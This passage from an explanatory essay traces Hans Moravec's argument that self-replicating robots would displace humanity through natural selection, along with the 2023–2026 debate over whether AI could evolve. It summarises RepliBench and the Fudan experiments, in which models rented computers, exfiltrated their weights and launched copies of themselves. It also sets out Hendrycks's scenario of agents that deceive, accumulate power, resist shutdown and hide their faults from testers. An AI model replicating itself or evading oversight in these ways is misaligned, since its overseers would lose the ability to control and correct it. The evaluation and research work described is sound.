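# The 1990s argument that competing robots would displace humanity, and its use in Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

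## The forecasters and the argument in outline

In the late twentieth century, a few writers on robotics and computing predicted that machines able to build other machines would one day outcompete human beings. The most detailed version came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who developed it in essays and books between 1978 and 1998. He thought that robots that multiply, vary and compete for matter, energy and space would undergo natural selection, as plants and animals do. Biological people, who cost more to support and change more slowly, would lose ground to them even if no robot meant harm. Moravec largely welcomed the prospect because he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, its "mind children". In April 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted Moravec in *Wired* magazine and presented his prediction as a warning.

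### Moravec and his timetable

Moravec built his first robot at the age of ten, out of tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. For his Stanford doctorate, received in 1980, he worked on a robot with a television camera that a large computer steered by remote control through cluttered obstacle courses, which took about five hours. He then moved to Carnegie Mellon, directed its Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005, and in 2003 co-founded Seegrid, which makes industrial vehicles that steer by vision. His two books for general readers are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. His curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, dates *Robot* to November 1998, but Case's review of the book, *Progress in Robotics* (2000), gives 1999.

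The timetable in these writings rests on the conviction that robots improve about as fast as researchers get faster computers. Moravec came to this view in the early 1970s, while he was programming stereoscopic vision on a mainframe far too slow to do the job in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts the disagreement and his repeated attempts to estimate the shortfall in computing power.

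Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the best understood piece of nervous tissue. *Rise of the Robots*, his December 1999 article in *Scientific American*, gives the calculation. The retina covers about a million small regions of the image and detects an edge or a movement about ten times a second in each, making ten million detections a second. An efficient computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina's work is equivalent to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing tissue, which gives 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

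The calculation assumes that brain tissue does about as much computing per gram everywhere as it does in the retina. The forecast also assumes that a sufficiently powerful computer can learn or run whatever a brain does. Moravec acknowledged the second assumption and said it would be refuted if robots still lacked some human or animal skill once their computers had matched the computing power of the whole brain.

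Moravec expected this computing power to reach the world through what he called universal robots, mass-produced machines that run different programs for different jobs, much as a personal computer does with information. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he described four generations of these robots, one per decade, and assigned each a level of computing power. In the *Scientific American* article, he kept the four generations but raised the computing power for each.

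| Decade | Power, 1993 essay | Power, 1999 article | Animal comparison | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | 5,000 MIPS | Reptile | Moves about, finds and handles objects, runs fixed programs |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | 100,000 MIPS | Small mammal | Learns on the job |
| 2020–2030 | 1 million MIPS | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Simulates its surroundings and rehearses |
| 2030–2040 | 3 million MIPS | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasons and understands language |

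In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) explained most of the robot generations with the example of a robot that bangs its elbow on a cabinet while cooking beef Stroganoff. The owner of a first-generation robot has to find it another place to work or ask the software maker for a fix. A second-generation robot has several ways of doing each step, each with a numerical weight. A collision lowers the weight of whatever the robot has just done, so after enough collisions it switches to the other hand. A third-generation robot rehearses in simulation, hitting its elbow many times there, and then cooks the real dish correctly. The fourth generation joins that simulator to a reasoning program. In the 1993 essay, Moravec supposed that a person could give such a robot a general goal like "earn a living" or "make more robots", and that the robot would work out the detailed program. The later argument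 depends entirely on fourth-generation robots.

Moravec raised his estimates of human-level computing power between 1993 and 1999. In a 1993 essay he gave the human-class robot 3 million MIPS and put the emulation of a whole brain at 10 million MIPS, or ten trillion operations a second. By 1999 he was using 100 million MIPS for both, about thirty times his earlier figure for the robot and ten times his figure for the brain. The brain estimate rose because he had first scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and later scaled by volume, reasoning that brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. A tenfold change from a new scaling rule shows how rough the estimate was. It affected the forecast dates less than one might expect, because Moravec reckoned that computing power at a given price had doubled every two years before 1980, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every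 year in the 1990s. With yearly doublings, a tenfold increase takes a little over three years.

The timetable has been only partly accurate. Moravec had already been too early once, when he predicted "truly smart machines by 2010" in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978). In the 1999 article he expected that by 2010 mobile robots as big as people could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By then many homes had a small self-driving vacuum cleaner, close to the first consumer robot he had expected, but nothing the size of a person. The trainable household robot he forecast for 2010–2020 did not become a mass product either.

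Moravec's hardware forecast was much more accurate. In 2004 he expected a $1,000 personal computer to perform 100 trillion operations a second by about 2030, and by the mid-2020s a single high-end graphics card costing about $2,000 could already do roughly that much arithmetic. The computing arrived more or less on schedule without the general-purpose robot bodies, which counts against his view that computing power sets the pace. He also got the order wrong. Fluent language, which he expected only in the fourth generation of robots, came to ordinary software in the early 2020s, before dexterous household robots. This is a little odd, since he had stressed that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. His date for human-level robots is still in the future.

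### Other forecasters

The idea was more than a century old when Moravec took it up. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed Cellarius. Butler supposed that machines were evolving and would become humanity's masters, and he called for "war to the death" against them. Taken literally, the letter puts him among the forecasters who feared the machines, but it is unclear how seriously he meant it. An essay on the philosophy site Integral World finds some irony in it.

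The historian George Dyson borrowed Butler's title for his 1997 book, *Darwin Among the Machines*. Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, describes it as an argument, presented as an intellectual history, that all intelligence is collective and that a global intelligence is emerging from the connections among people and their machines. Dyson was ambivalent about this. He placed himself on the side of nature and added that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of machines".

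Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, feared the outcome, warning in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines more intelligent than people would come to dominate them. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil was at least as cheerful as Moravec. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that people would merge with their machines during the twenty-first century, so it would make much less sense to ask who replaces whom.

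Moravec welcomed the prospect of intelligent machines while recognizing that they could displace humanity. In *Mind Children*, he wrote of a world in which cultural change has swept the human race away, "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but denied that this would be oblivion. In *Robot*, he called intelligent machines "children of our minds", who would learn human skills and share human goals and values (Moravec, 1998). The forecasters who expected machines to surpass humans thus disagreed mainly about how good or bad that would be, which does not settle whether it would happen.

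### Selection and fitness

Moravec's version of the argument relies heavily on two terms from biology, selection and fitness. Selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies, or hold more resources, become a larger share of the whole. It requires copies to resemble their originals, since otherwise a successful variant could not pass on its advantage. Fitness is the rate at which a variant multiplies or gains resources relative to its rivals, so the fittest robot need not be the strongest, the cleverest or the morally best.

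A small difference in annual growth, if it lasts, gives the faster-growing line of robots near-total dominance. Suppose that two lines start with 1,000 machines each, and that one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 5 per cent. The ratio between them after *t* years is (1.10/1.05) to the power *t*. After fifty years the fast line has about 117,000 machines and the slow line about 11,500, so the fast line makes up 91 per cent of the total. After a century it makes up 99 per cent.

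The slow line in this example has lost share without losing any machines. It starts to shrink only when something both lines need, such as ore, energy or room, runs short and the fast line takes more of it. Displacement is this loss of resources and place to a better competitor, whether or not the competitor attacks. Much of the dispute over Moravec's forecast is about whether people would be in the slow line's position before the shortage or after it.

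### The argument step by step

Moravec spread his case over several essays and books and did not number its steps. Put in order, they run roughly as follows.

1. Machines become able to reproduce, and to run mining, manufacture and research, without human help.
2. These machines differ from one another, pass their differences on, and compete for matter, energy and space.
3. Selection favours the machines that expand fastest.
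4. Superior competitors displace inferior ones that need the same resources.
5. Laws, taxes and built-in rules can restrain the machines for a while, but not for ever.
6. So machines displace biological people.

In his 1978 essay, Moravec pictured solar-powered factories in the asteroids that would mine raw material and turn it into more robots and more factories. If the factories reproduced faster than they wore out, he wrote, their number would grow exponentially. Human supervisors would be expensive to keep in space, so there would be economic pressure to use more and more machinery per person, and eventually no people at all. In *Mind Children* he called the point at which machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves a "genetic takeover", because human culture could from then on pass from machine to machine without human genes.

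Moravec explained why people would build their own replacements by applying selection to human societies, before any robots compete among themselves. He argued that societies that automate grow richer and stronger than those that do not, and that the ones able to sustain the fastest expansion eventually dominate. In his view, if the United States alone stopped technical development, it would fall to Soviet arms or to the commercial success of its trading partners. He thought a halt by the whole human race very unlikely, and also undesirable, since a stagnant species would eventually meet a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster it could not handle. This reasoning is easy to overlook because it comes before the numbered steps, but it supplies the motive for the first step. It depends on the assumption that rivals cannot agree to stop, which is a weakness of any argument from rivalry.

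Moravec discusses competition among the machines most fully in his 1993 essay. He expected fully automated robot companies to compete for human customers on Earth and to send divisions out into the solar system. He called the divisions that outlived their parent companies Exes, a word he also used for former humans who had given up their legal standing and left Earth. Exes would redesign themselves at will, trade inventions, merge and occasionally fight, and any that fell behind would probably become raw material for their neighbours. Because no mind can foresee everything, some designs would fail and others would spread, so he wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter".

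The argument does not involve people until the claim about superior competitors. Moravec applied that claim to them because he saw intelligent machines, "however benevolent", as "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". The machines would cost less to make and maintain than a human worker, so the same resources would support more of them. In *Robot* he supported this with a comparison to the marsupials of South America. The claim does not require the machines to be conscious, hostile or even interested in people.

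The claim about law matters more than its place near the end suggests, because Moravec's own picture of the middle of this century is comfortable. In the 1993 essay, human voters build obedience to the law into the robot companies, tax them, and live on the proceeds in what he describes as a long retirement for the original human race. *Robots* (1999), a notice of *Robot* in The Futurist, repeats his less flattering comparisons of people in that position to pets or animals in a nature preserve. The danger in the essay comes from space, where companies beyond the reach of taxes and voters gradually rewrite the rules that people gave them. Moravec thought that humans who stayed too long on "slow Earth" before leaving might routinely become food for the Exes already out there. Whether those who never left would fare any better depends on how long the companies follow the rules.

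## Whether robots would evolve by natural selection

Moravec expected natural selection to determine the eventual outcome even for machines that design themselves. That could happen only if the machines formed the kind of population on which selection works. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the requirements in a 1970 paper, *The Units of Selection*, and the current debate about AI and evolution still uses his list. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich state them in *The Selfish Machine?*, individuals in a population must differ from one another, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

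Lewontin was writing about living things, so he could take reproduction for granted. For robots, reproduction is the condition most in doubt, so it should be counted as a fourth. The four conditions apply quite differently to Moravec's robot companies on Earth, his Exes in space, and the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

| Condition | Robot companies on Earth | Exes in space | AI systems, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
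| Reproduction | New divisions and splits, with parts from many suppliers | Seed colonies, but mostly growth and rebuilding | Software copies easily; people make the hardware |
| Variation | Companies compete with new designs | Each Ex redesigns itself | Developers and users change the systems on purpose |
| Inheritance | Built-in corporate law, product designs | "Constitutions" that Exes rarely alter | Reused code, data and training methods |
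| Source of differences in fitness | Customers, taxes, courts | Rivals, accidents, shortages | Developers, buyers and regulators, under competition |

Meeting the conditions does not settle which way a population will change. For that, biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1970. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relies on it to extend Darwin's theory to machines. As Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out, the equation contains nothing about genes or biology:

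Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the amount of some trait in each individual, w is the number of copies that individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers any change in the trait between an original and its copies.

Suppose one delivery robot runs for 10 hours on a charge and leaves one copy, while another runs for 20 hours and leaves three. The average running time rises from 15 hours to 17.5 in the next generation. If the designers also take 2.5 hours of battery out of every new robot to save weight, the average stays at 15. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold in both cases. Much of the disagreement about AI is in effect about how much traits change on average between original and copy, and about who or what determines how many copies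 each robot leaves.

### Reproducing a factory

Robot companies on Earth would have the least trouble reproducing. They could buy parts instead of making them all, and people already form new firms out of old ones all the time. Moravec expected the law to treat a robot company much as it treats existing companies, with a right to own property but no right to life, so that competition could kill it. He also wanted anti-trust rules that would make an overgrown company split into competing ones. He meant these rules to guard against collusion, but they would also make successful companies multiply.

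Moravec thought that high taxes on large, dangerous facilities would push companies to do their heaviest research in space, where sunlight is plentiful and the vacuum does not harm electronics. Because a company there would have no suppliers nearby, it would launch a small seed colony of machines to an asteroid or small moon, let it grow to the size it needed, and have it send product designs back to Earth. The colony was much like the asteroid factories in his 1978 essay. Moravec described it in a few sentences and did not list the machinery.

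In the summer of 1980, NASA brought a team together at the University of Santa Clara to design, among other things, a factory on the Moon that could build a copy of itself. The team's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), describes a "seed", or starting set of machines, weighing about 100 tonnes. Some machines would melt lunar soil into a hard floor. Others would dig up soil and refine it, and a fabrication plant would cast most of the parts from basalt or metal. Mobile robots would assemble the parts into a second factory under a roof of solar cells. The team considered a year a plausible time to make one copy.

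The hard part is closure, the team's term for a factory's ability to make everything that goes into it. The factory has to make every kind of part, in large enough quantities and fast enough. Adding a machine to make a missing part may not help, because the new machine has parts of its own. Microchips are very hard to make, unlike beams and brackets. The design included a chip plant, but the team also considered shipping chips and other small, difficult components from Earth, which it compared to vitamins. With those shipments, the team thought a factory might make more than nine-tenths of its own mass.

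Full closure is attractive because it would allow exponential growth. A 100-tonne seed factory that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 1.07 billion in thirty years, to 107 billion tonnes of machinery. That is more than fifty times the mass of steel that the world's mills now make in a year. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the factory doubled every five years, it would reach only 6,400 tonnes over the same period.

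It is at least as sensitive to closure. If 4 per cent of each factory has to come from Earth, the first copy needs 4 tonnes of imports, and the thirtieth doubling needs more than 2 billion tonnes. Growth then depends on rockets and on chip plants on Earth, and stops being exponential once those cannot keep up.

The only system known to be able to make all of its own parts on an industrial scale is a whole industrial economy, with people in it. A single machine of the type that prints the most advanced chips has around 100,000 parts, supplied by thousands of firms. Nobody has built a factory of any size that can make all its own parts. The seed colony may still be possible, since bacteria make all their own parts in a volume far too small to see, and robots as capable as Moravec's fourth generation could redesign the factory around the materials they found. But to reproduce without people,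 machines would need mining, chemistry and manufacturing as well as intelligence, which makes Joy's "small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species look larger than he suggested.

### Copying software

Software barely has a closure problem. Any computer with enough storage can copy an AI model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Running the copy takes specialized chips, however, and the model does not make those. Copying an AI system therefore spreads it over computers that people have already built, and human industry limits how many copies can run at once.

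Evaluators have measured whether a model could do the copying by itself. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests called RepliBench. RepliBench divides replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, starting a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, and the institute tried five models on them in controlled settings. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half of its attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 families on the hardest variants alone.

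The models could often rent cloud computers or copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they did badly at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the five yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, but thought the capability might soon emerge. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60 per cent for that year's best models, up from about 5 per cent in 2023.

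Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a bolder claim in December 2024. They gave two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, tools for operating a computer and told them to replicate. Meta's model set up a separate running copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine of ten. These success rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the trials skipped most of the steps that were difficult in RepliBench. The models were already on a machine that held their weights and had enough computing power for a second copy.

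High scores on the parts of a task can also overstate performance on the whole task. If a model had an independent 70 per cent chance of success at each of RepliBench's four abilities, it would manage all four in a row only 24 per cent of the time. But developers have released several generations of stronger models since these tests, so the 2025 scores are better treated as a minimum for 2026. Software is therefore probably close to being able to meet the reproduction condition without human help, but physical industry is not.

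### Copies that differ

A population of perfect copies cannot evolve by natural selection. If every robot is identical, those that survive a shortage are no different from those that do not, so the next generation is no better adapted. Living things vary because cells occasionally make errors when copying DNA. Boudry and Friederich give an initial error rate of about 1 in 100,000 units of DNA, which proofreading and repair reduce to at most 1 in 10 billion in cells like ours. Digital copying can be even more accurate, because a computer can compare the copy with the original and try again. Most computer viruses are therefore only marginal examples of Darwinian evolution, because they have no source of new variants, although some spread faster than others.

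Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. He started with a single program of 80 instructions and had to introduce errors deliberately, by making the system flip bits at random. Parasites that nobody had designed soon appeared. These were programs of 45 instructions that could not copy themselves and ran their neighbours' copying code instead. Tierra is good evidence that Lewontin's conditions are enough to produce evolution in a computer, although Ray kept it inside a closed simulation.

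Robots would not need to wait for accidental changes, because they could change their designs deliberately. Moravec's examples were radios, which switched from vacuum tubes to transistors while keeping the same circuit, and bridges, which switched from stone to iron while keeping the arch. No animal species could suddenly grow an iron skeleton, but a species that engineered its own future might. This kind of change belongs to the second term of Price's equation, and if it were accurate enough, selection would have very little effect.

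In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) argued that predictions would not be accurate enough, because foresight is limited and even prototypes reveal only short-term problems.

Evolution requires inheritance as well as the failure of bad designs, because an Ex that survived by luck would have nothing useful to pass on. Moravec proposed that Exes would inherit what he called constitutions, which he compared to DNA. An Ex would often change its detailed design but almost never change its constitution, a small set of general principles, because nobody could calculate the long-run effects of being a little more generous or aggressive. Variant constitutions would spread or die out according to how their owners fared.

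The constitutions make the account Darwinian, but only weakly. Moravec wrote that Exes would "propagate less by reproduction than reconstruction". Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's scheme for grading how Darwinian a population is. They count empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, among the marginal cases. A modest number of huge, long-lived Exes would also be a marginal case. Exes would also trade inventions and even whole personalities, which would weaken selection because a successful design would no longer stay with the line that produced it.

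Boudry and Friederich go further and ask why machines far more intelligent than people would put up with blind selection when they could plan their own development. Moravec's point about foresight is a fairly good reply. A planner can control its own design but not what equally clever rivals will do, so selection among them continues whether or not any of them wants it. The reply works only while there are many independent planners and none can make rules for the rest.

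### Breeding and natural selection

Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions to AI. He argues that there will be many AI agents with different abilities and goals because armies, companies and private users want different things. Later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers reuse architectures, data and training environments. He calls this resemblance retention and argues that evolution requires only this, not literal reproduction. He expects agents that are more accurate, cheaper or harder to switch off to spread faster.

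In Hendrycks's hypothetical example, companies give their agents open-ended goals with constraints, and a less scrupulous firm replaces "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do the same work as a stricter one, and can also cheat when cheating would help. The firm does better, rivals copy it, and people remove oversight that seems to slow things down. After many rounds, the most common agents deceive, gather power and resist shutdown. Hendrycks calls them selfish, meaning only that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. In his view, Lewontin's conditions guarantee some selection of this kind, but its intensity is uncertain and rises with the speed of adaptation, the variety of agents and the strength of competition.

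Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development satisfies the conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also satisfies them, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from having puppies. Biologists usually consider a species domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They argue that Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's broad definition of selection, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without a breeder. They accept that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI for lethality just as people have bred fighting dogs.

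Hendrycks had anticipated the distinction between natural and artificial selection in an appendix and rejected it. He wrote that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so calling the selection artificial makes little difference. A developer who breeds a gentle agent may lose the market to one who does not.

The dispute is about whether buyers and regulators would reward safe behaviour under competitive pressure. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer over decades despite commercial or national rivalry. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. These cases are persuasive for dangers the public can see, but less so for an agent that merely appears useful, because customers who cannot detect the fault will reward it. Hendrycks expects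 this trait, among others, to spread. Boudry and Friederich answer that early breeders got the animals they wanted without understanding genes. They are right, but a farmer could tell whether a dog bit people, and the dog did not know it was being selected, whereas an AI agent might know and hide its faults.

An AI agent might know it is being tested and hide its aims in order to pass. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would already need selfish aims to do this, so deception cannot explain where selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to an argument that rests on selection alone. It does not answer those who think self-preservation could arise in another way, for example because almost any goal is easier to achieve if one continues to exist. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave that possibility aside. They seem right that Lewontin's conditions do not by themselves predict selfish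 machines, but Hendrycks still has a good case that careful developers cannot control the outcome on their own.

Moravec's scenario contains both situations. Under his plan for Earth, customers decide which companies earn enough to survive, and voters and built-in laws constrain all of them, which is domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense. The Exes are beyond these controls. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) made nearly the same distinction between "tame" superintelligences, which people might induce to support them for a while, and "wild" ones beyond human constraint, "to whom the future belongs". Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs which compete and reproduce without supervision would be a grave danger to human societies. Their paper therefore counts more against predictions of selfish machines in a regulated market than against Moravec's forecast for space.

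### The 2026 debate on evolvable AI

In 2026, biologists were disputing how close AI is to evolving outside human control. In *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domestic and feral AI, so they side with Boudry and Friederich against Hendrycks on the theory, but they are much more worried than Boudry and Friederich about current trends. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, they stress that AI could pass on improvements acquired during use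 and could improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations.

Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. The program keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model rewrite it, tests the result, and adds workable versions to the archive. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents vary, they inherit code from their parents, and the better ones tend to have more descendants. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the tests, so the process is breeding rather than natural selection. He seems to be right about the published system. The example does show that a program can already generate useful variation in itself, which natural selection requires and exact copying does not provide.

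Müller and colleagues also object that breeders have mostly selected animals for traits such as coat colour or milk, which do not affect whether people can control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which does affect control. Boudry answers that chess programs have grown far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison seems weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas developers are now building agents that operate computers and write software.

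Decentralization is a harder problem for Boudry. Anyone can download and modify an AI model whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues think the resulting mix of hobbyists, competitors and criminals is more like an ecology than like husbandry. Boudry points out that thousands of farmers produced the medieval crop varieties without a central plan, and that many selectors with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. But those farmers all controlled which seeds they sowed. Once a copy of a model can find and pay for its own computer, there may be nobody choosing which copies spread, so results like RepliBench's matter more here than the number of breeders.

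Boudry concedes that machines could come under natural selection. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of his essay, describes Darwinian selection as a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and he complains that writers on AI risk neglect it. He also thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually reproduce without supervision, through accident or malice. Attempts to wipe it out would then favour the copies that are hardest to find, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software rather than a catastrophe. His concession matters more to the question of whether machines could evolve this way than his optimism about the result.

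In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Their argument supports acting early but adds no evidence that the danger is near. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), a letter to the same journal, Rana and Singh make the more practical complaint that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how evolvable a deployed system is, alongside the usual checks for capability and bias. RepliBench comes closest to measuring reproduction, but the assessment they want would also have to measure whether the copies differ, whether the differences persist from one copy to the next, and whether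 anyone still decides which copies get a computer to run on.

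## Why selection would favour machines that expand

Moravec's forecast requires a population of machines and selection that consistently favours one kind over others. He claimed that the machines gaining resources fastest would end up with most of them. He developed this argument most fully for the Exes, machines living in space beyond the reach of human law, though he warned that he could offer only "crude hints" about them.

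### Life among the Exes

In Moravec's account, the Exes would specialise as animals do. Some would hold territory in the solar system, near the planets, close to the Sun or out among the comets, and others would leave for nearby stars. Large Exes would sometimes divide or plant seed colonies, and small ones would sometimes merge. Parasites would evolve in hardware and software. Many would start as components of a larger Ex, much as the contagious cancers of dogs began as cells in one dog. Moravec compared the scene to pond water under a microscope, except that the creatures might be as big as planets.

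Neighbours that absorbed a lagging Ex would keep its useful thoughts as well as its materials. Moravec called this being "eaten", but he did not always mean it violently. A human about to become an Ex might negotiate good terms for absorption in advance, like a graduating student meeting company recruiters.

Moravec expected occasional clashes but little open war, because superintelligent foresight would let most rivals settle. The political scientist James Fearon set out the logic for states in 1995. Suppose two Exes want an asteroid field worth 100 units, and each would lose 20 units by going to war. Both know that the stronger Ex has a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 40 units on average to the stronger Ex and 20 to the weaker, so any deal that gives the stronger between 40 and 80 units leaves both better off than a war.

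Rational rivals can still fail to reach such a deal. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on whether competition will decide the long-term future, discusses two obstacles: one side may know things the other does not, and both may be unable to commit to keeping their promises. The second obstacle looks serious for Exes because they grow at different speeds. If a slow-growing Ex expects that in a century its neighbour will be strong enough to eat it, it has a reason to attack now, whatever the neighbour promises.

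Moravec argued that reputation would encourage honesty among Exes. He estimated that a human can maintain about two hundred personal relationships, whereas an Ex would have a memory more like a credit bureau's, with room for billions. Trustworthy Exes would find partners for trade and joint ventures far more easily than cheats, and since Exes might live indefinitely, a bad reputation would hurt them for a very long time. This is a good reason to expect honesty among Exes that need each other, but a much weaker one for an Ex that has grown large enough to do without partners. Moravec did not say what would restrain such an Ex.

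A reputation is useful only if something about its owner stays the same. Exes would redesign themselves constantly, but their constitutions could provide the stable part. Moravec called constitutions "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world". He said an Ex's constitution would relate to its detailed design as a nation's constitution does to its laws, or a person's fundamental beliefs to their general knowledge. Occasionally, an Ex would alter a principle slightly, by accident or after much study, or adopt part of another's constitution.

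If the Exes' moral code is also their DNA, as in Moravec's account, it will consist of whatever principles spread, and decency will last only as long as it is an advantage. Moravec was fairly optimistic about which principles would spread. He expected former companies to keep much of corporate law, and he saw no reason why former humans would choose to become psychopaths. But he thought the long-run effects of aggressiveness and prolific reproduction were hard to predict.

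Competition would continue after the nearby territory had run out. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec told Blair that the robots nearest Earth would be surrounded by other robots and would have to compete through better ideas. They would earn more by using their matter to compute than to do physical work, and would gradually turn themselves into something close to pure computer.

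In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, first published in 1992, Moravec estimated how much room this would create. If every 100 atoms in the solar system stored one bit, and a simulated person with body and surroundings took up a billion billion bits, the solar system could hold 10³⁰ cities of a million people. Programs would trade discoveries for memory and processing time, and those that earned too little would shrink and disappear or merge with others. Expansion here therefore means gaining resources, which an Ex can do without moving outward.

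When Moravec presented the essay at a NASA conference in 1993, some participants doubted that near-immortal minds would keep a competitive drive, and others wondered whether the machines might become addicted to pleasures they induced in themselves. The workshop notes record Moravec's assumption that the machines would inherit the drive from their origins as products designed to win markets. He has a better answer than the one in the notes, which is that selection would favour expansion even if most machines did not want to compete. If most of them retire into private pleasure and a few continue to grow, those few will eventually own most of what there is.

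### The arithmetic of selection

The calculation behind that claim takes one line. A variant's new share of the total is its old share times its growth factor, divided by the average growth factor of the whole population:

p′ = p · w / w̄

Here p is the variant's share of all resources, w is the factor by which the variant's resources grow in one round, and w̄ is the average growth factor of all variants, weighted by share. Evolutionary game theorists call this rule the replicator equation. A variant gains share whenever it grows faster than average, even if it grows slowly.

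Suppose that one lineage of Exes has 1 per cent of all resources and grows by 10 per cent a round, while its rivals grow by 8 per cent. After one round its share is about 1.018 per cent, a change too small to notice. But the ratio of its resources to its rivals' rises by a factor of 1.10/1.08 every round, so the lineage has 6 per cent of all resources after 100 rounds, 28 per cent after 200, half after about 250 and 99 per cent by round 500.

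The size of the advantage mostly affects how long this takes. The table keeps the lineage's growth at 1 per cent and 10 per cent and changes only the rivals.

| Rivals' growth per round | Rounds until the lineage has half |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 99 |
| 8 per cent | 250 |
| 9 per cent | 503 |
| 9.9 per cent | about 5,050 |

Small differences therefore decide the outcome, but slowly. The lineage in the example needs 250 years to reach half if a round is a year, and 2,500 years if a round is a decade. Its advantage has to last for most of that time. Assadi points out that rapid technological change can interrupt the process, because a practice that is advantageous at one level of technology may not be at the next. He thinks this is partly why modern societies can sustain many disadvantageous practices. If technology eventually stops changing much, selection would have time to finish.

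A variant with a small advantage can also die out by chance while it is rare. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a single new variant with a small advantage has a chance of roughly twice that advantage of becoming established in a large, stable population. An Ex whose new constitution gave it the 1.85 per cent edge in the example would have a chance of just under 4 per cent. Selection is therefore much more reliable among millions of small competitors than among a few dozen very large ones, and Moravec's Exes might be either.

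The example also assumes that resources keep growing. The rivals' holdings multiply about 230 million times during the 250 rounds, and no lineage could sustain that growth for long. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues more generally that colonisation cannot stay exponential, because every colonist takes up room. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time.

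The same rule gives the rate at which slow lineages shrink after growth stops. Once the fast lineage holds nearly everything and the total is fixed, its growth factor falls to about 1 and that of the slow lineages to 1.08/1.10, or about 0.98. The slow lineages then lose 1.8 per cent of their resources every round, so their holdings halve every 38 rounds. This assumes that the fast lineage can take resources from the others, which depends on how well they can defend themselves.

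### Hanson's colonists and Bostrom's workers

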